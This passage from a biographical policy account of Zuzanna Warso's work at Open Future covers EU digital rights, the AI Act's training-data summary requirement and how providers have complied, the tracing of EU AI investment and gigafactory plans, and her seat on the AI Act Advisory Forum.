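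Even established rights are hard to enforce. Warso cites findings that authorities have applied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, slowly and unevenly. She suspects the underlying cause is a conflict between the platforms' commercial interests and the conditions people need to enjoy their rights.

She is also critical of the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the EU institutions signed in December 2022. Open Future had counted the Declaration's inclusion of digital public spaces among the year's achievements, while admitting that the text was far from perfect. Warso points out that the Declaration treats participation in these spaces as a principle rather than a right. In EU law, a principle can guide how courts interpret legislation, but nobody can claim it directly in court.

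Warso suggests exploring collective bargaining and collective legal action to address harm to groups, the problem she had raised a year earlier. She also proposes "environmental digital rights", which would cover the making, use and disposal of technology. She had an interest in the subject outside Open Future, as a lecturer at the School of Ecopoetics in Warsaw. She describes these rights as a way of framing environmental concerns, not as new human or consumer rights. Used this way, they would give nobody anything to enforce, which is the same weakness she finds in the Declaration's principles.

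She concludes that creating public spaces matters as much as regulating platforms and defending rights on them. If the business model is at fault, better enforcement can limit the damage, but someone also has to pay for spaces that work differently. Keller had proposed a European fund to do this in December 2022, so Warso gave a human rights argument for a policy that Open Future already supported.

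## Research on AI transparency and European AI investment

In 2024 Warso returned to AI, which she had studied for SIENNA. She worked first on the disclosure of training data, then on how the EU funds AI.

### What the AI Act requires

Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and rarely disclose which sites or books they used. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

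Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights under EU law. It also mentions the need to protect trade secrets, and says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Legislators therefore left the AI Office to decide how much detail is enough.

### The 2024 proposal

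In June 2024, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposed an answer in *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), which explained who needs the information and drafted its own template. Warso was the lead author, with contributions from Paul Keller and Maximilian Gahntz, a Mozilla employee. According to Open Future, Mozilla also gave it $50,000 that year for its work on the training data rules. In 2025, the European AI & Society Fund gave it €41,375 for work on the Act's copyright provisions.

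The European Parliament had proposed the requirement in response to concerns among organisations of authors and other rightholders. EU copyright law lets AI developers mine works they can lawfully access, unless the copyright holder has opted out. An author who has opted out can't check whether a developer complied without knowing what it collected.

Warso and her co-authors argue that many other people have legitimate interests too. Anyone may ask a company to show, correct or delete their personal data, but they first have to know that the company holds it. Models sometimes reproduce their training data, the co-authors argue, and under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy, even if a model does not reveal it. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind companies directly, so this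 argument relies on states' duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Warso and her co-authors also mention researchers who want to trace a model's biases to its data, victims of discrimination who need to know who was at fault, and small developers looking for good data.

Under their blueprint, a provider would give the total size of the training data and list every dataset with its share of the total. For material from the web, the provider would explain how it chose what to collect and list the most important domains. Other questions cover opt-outs, the legal basis for using personal data, anonymisation, the diversity of the data, and the recruitment of workers to label it. Another question, familiar from Warso's work for the Commission, is whether anyone carried out an ethical review of the data collection. A second version followed in September 2024. In *Sufficiently detailed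 summary*, Warso, Keller and Gahntz write that one of its main changes was to ask providers to name the sources of each dataset.

The main objection concerns trade secrets. Choosing and cleaning data takes skill and money, and some companies have admitted they keep theirs secret partly to stay ahead of competitors. Warso and her co-authors reject this as a blanket excuse for withholding information from people with legitimate reasons to know it. They also argue that secrecy harms competition, for instance by helping large companies obtain preferential licences.

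This is a good answer for data sources, but the blueprint also calls for the measures and cut-off points used to decide what goes into a dataset. Those describe how a dataset is made more than what it contains, and including them is hard to reconcile with the recital, which says the summary should preferably avoid technical detail.

### The Commission's template

The AI Office published its template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the obligation took effect. Warso compared it with the blueprint in Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025).

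| Subject | Blueprint | AI Office template |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | Number of works or tokens (the units of text a model processes), and size in gigabytes | Broad ranges |
| Scraped websites | Top 5 percent or 100,000 domains, listed separately for text, images and video | Top 10 percent of domains, "in a representative manner" across types of content |
| Licensed data | Source, licence and whether it is exclusive | Minimal disclosure |
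| Filtering and other processing | Methods, criteria and reasons | General description |

Both documents cover every stage of training and sort the sources into similar categories. The AI Office's explanatory notice also recognises interests beyond copyright, such as privacy and academic freedom. Warso attributes this to the proposal's influence. The resemblance is close, although recital 107 already mentioned both pre-training and training.

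She is most critical of the rule on scraped websites. Ten percent is a larger share than five, but the template does not clearly require a separate list for each type of content. If a model learned mostly from text, large text sites could fill the list, leaving out the sites that supplied its images and video. She also expects providers to answer questions about illegal content with stock phrases about state-of-the-art filtering.

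Warso blames industry lobbying and a growing desire in Brussels for simpler regulation. She gives no direct evidence of the AI Office's reasons, and the recital's wording also favoured a less technical form.

The timetable gave companies more leeway. Providers of new models had to publish a summary from 2 August 2025, but providers of existing models have until August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to Slaughter and May, a London law firm.

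### What providers have published

In December 2025, Warso and Keller complained in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models with only a short passage about the training data. They suspected that the companies were waiting for enforcement to begin. They also made a new argument that summaries of training data would reveal no real trade secrets, because the big developers all seem to use everything publicly available for their basic training. The 2024 proposal, however, treated secrecy about data as a significant competitive advantage. Both claims can be true if the advantage lies in licensed data and data from users, but then the new argument applies only to public data.

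By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only five public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI models. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they scored the five on 242 measures of transparency and usefulness, such as whether the information was complete and whether people could find and understand it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that four of the five passed. The Swiss model Apertus got top marks and Microsoft's Phi failed.

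They conclude that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. Gahntz had co-written the 2024 proposal and Mozilla supported the study, so it is not an independent test of the standards they proposed. Open-source developers also have less to lose from disclosure, so their example proves that a good summary is feasible, but not that a more secretive company would lose nothing by publishing one.

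The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the count. On 7 August 2026, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported many new summaries. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that still lacked one. The increase around the start of enforcement supports Warso and Keller's suspicion that companies had been waiting. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, two of the models they had criticised, now have summaries.

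The summaries are mediocre. The lab gives OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's a C and a D+. In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, so outsiders could not check whether the big developers use the same data. The AI Office is now investigating compliance.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare disclosure rules with nutrition labels and find that, even when summaries are honest, the rules can fail because they require the wrong information for their purpose, because nobody enforces them, or because companies comply without changing what they do. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used her photographs needs a way to look them up, which a general description of the data does not provide. Outsiders also struggle to check a description by testing the model,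 because a model can memorise a text without readily reproducing it.

The blueprint has the same weakness. It was written in the knowledge that researchers had built search tools for large training collections, but it does not ask providers to offer one. Warso and Keller had already conceded in December 2025 that the summaries might not help individuals exercise their rights. They still wanted them, because proof that all major models depend on the same public material could shift the debate towards sharing the profits with those who sustain that material. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from the one in recital 107 and could probably be met with a list of the main websites.

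### Tracing the money

Warso began to write about industrial policy, contributing a chapter on public digital infrastructure to the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024). Between 2024 and 2025 she was a fellow at the critical infrastructure lab at the University of Amsterdam. She is now a fellow at the university's Institute for Information Law (IViR), which lists investment, transparency and infrastructure governance among her current subjects.

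In 2025, AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative, gave Open Future €480,000 to study how public and private investment decisions shape AI in the EU. The grant exceeded the organisation's income in 2022. The Bertelsmann Foundation had given €35,000 in 2024 for a white paper on public AI infrastructure.

In *From Frameworks to Factories*, Warso and Keseru (2026) ask whether outsiders can trace the money behind the EU's AI announcements. They start with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's February 2025 promise to mobilise €200 billion. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and the remaining €50 billion was to come through InvestAI, a Commission initiative. The Commission set aside €20 billion for AI gigafactories, computing centres with around 100,000 advanced processors each.

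Warso and Keseru reviewed EU spending databases, the disclosures of the European Investment Bank Group and commercial records of private investment. They found that announcements mix legal budget ceilings, guarantees, targets and pledges with money already spent. By their count, only €4.12 billion of the €200 billion was legally committed. That figure is the ceiling for the EU's whole contribution to its supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, which covers more than gigafactories. As of April 2026, the planned €20 billion facility had no final structure and had raised no private capital.

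Actual payments are hard to follow because the EU has no common label for spending on AI. The regional development funds have no code for it, and the European Investment Fund names the companies supported through one major programme but doesn't give the amounts. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended consistent labelling, but the Commission refused because of the cost and burden.

Private investment is even harder to trace. On the same day, the commercial database Crunchbase listed 8,036 European AI companies founded since 2020, while its rival Dealroom listed 13,361. Full access to such databases can cost up to €100,000 a year.

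Warso and Keseru want the Commission to adopt the auditors' labelling system, disclose more about who ultimately receives public money, and publish ledgers for large public-private schemes. They also call for standard disclosures on private investment, though they expect this to be politically harder.

The evidence for these recommendations is strong, but Warso and Keseru make a slip of the kind they warn against when they call the €200 billion a tenfold increase on the EU's 2018 goal. That goal was €20 billion a year for a decade, which also adds up to €200 billion.

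They also leave out spending from member states' own budgets. They acknowledge this limitation, but it is a large one. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) cites an OECD estimate of €257 billion for all AI investment in the EU in 2023. About €64 billion of that was public spending on putting AI to use, far more than the EU's own programmes provide.

In the same article, Warso asks whether the €150 billion in pledged private investment is new money or would have been invested anyway. Venture capital for European AI companies rose from about $10 billion in 2024 to $17.5 billion in 2025. Five years at the 2025 rate would total less than $90 billion, so venture capital alone cannot account for the pledge, but it remains unclear how much of the money is new.

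She has better evidence that the pledge came with conditions. The investors asked for simpler regulation, and companies in their initiative urged a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. Warso adopts the researcher Leevi Saari's argument that investors are now setting conditions for the state, when the state should be setting conditions for them.

### The gigafactories

In Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026), Warso examines who would supply and use the gigafactories. They would depend entirely on advanced processors from outside the EU, often with software that makes it hard to change supplier. Europe also has too few AI developers that need computing on this scale. Without enough customers, the sites could become "cathedrals in the desert", a phrase she takes from Kyosovska and Renda's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (2025). Or they could rent capacity to the big technology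 companies the EU wants to depend on less, in which case public money would subsidise those companies.

She recommends concentrating public investment on perhaps two or three sectors, compared with eleven in the Commission's strategy for AI adoption. She admits that openly picking winners would be politically contentious.

In summer 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactory sites. Warso explains the terms in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public authorities will promise to buy computing time, but private partners must pay for construction upfront. The EU's commitment may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match it. According to Open Future's *Steering AI Investment*, only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, against a headline figure of €30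 billion.

The terms support part of her concern about customers. Bidders may rely on large foreign cloud companies, whose services need not meet all of the tender's conditions on European sovereignty. But the tender also requires European control of the company coordinating each site and a plan for European software to be running by the fourth year. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to select the first sites in early 2027. It will be clearer whether these safeguards are enough once the winners' customers and investors are known.

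Other researchers are more worried about a shortage of computing power. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It proposes special zones with faster permits, so that private companies build more without much public spending. This would meet Warso's objection to subsidies but could deepen the dependence she fears, because the builders might be the same American companies.

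The Berlin think tank interface reports that start-ups welcome free access to public computing if it is quick and involves little bureaucracy, and calls the remaining obstacles "not insurmountable". Demand for free computing is encouraging, but it does not prove that enough customers would pay to keep a gigafactory in business. Warso also doubts that Europe should bet on AI that needs so much computing. This is the least developed part of her case, because she mentions alternatives without describing them.

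### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The Commission announced the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, and the next day Open Future (2026) named Warso as its representative. She is one of 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three European standards bodies.

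Under Article 67 of the AI Act, the Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can give them non-binding opinions and recommendations at their request. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. A separate Scientific Panel of 60 experts focuses on general-purpose AI models, the subject of Warso's work on training data. The Forum's mandate covers only the Act, so it gives her no formal say over EU investment in AI.

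Applications for the Advisory Forum had closed in September 2025. On 29 April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office to protest about the delay, in a letter published by ECNL (2026), a centre for non-profit law. EDRi, a digital rights network that includes Open Future, objected in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that well-connected groups were dominating discussions of the Act in the meantime. The signatories had also missed the chance to discuss the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, in the Forum. The Commission announced the Forum's members about five weeks after the letter.

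The Forum held its first meeting online on 19 June. Nearly three weeks later, ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reported that it had yet to settle its rules of procedure and choose its co-chairs. In August the European Commission said the vote on the rules was still to come, and its page on the Forum listed no opinions or recommendations. The rules will matter to Warso because only 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profits, and their influence will depend on how the Forum votes and who sits in its working groups.
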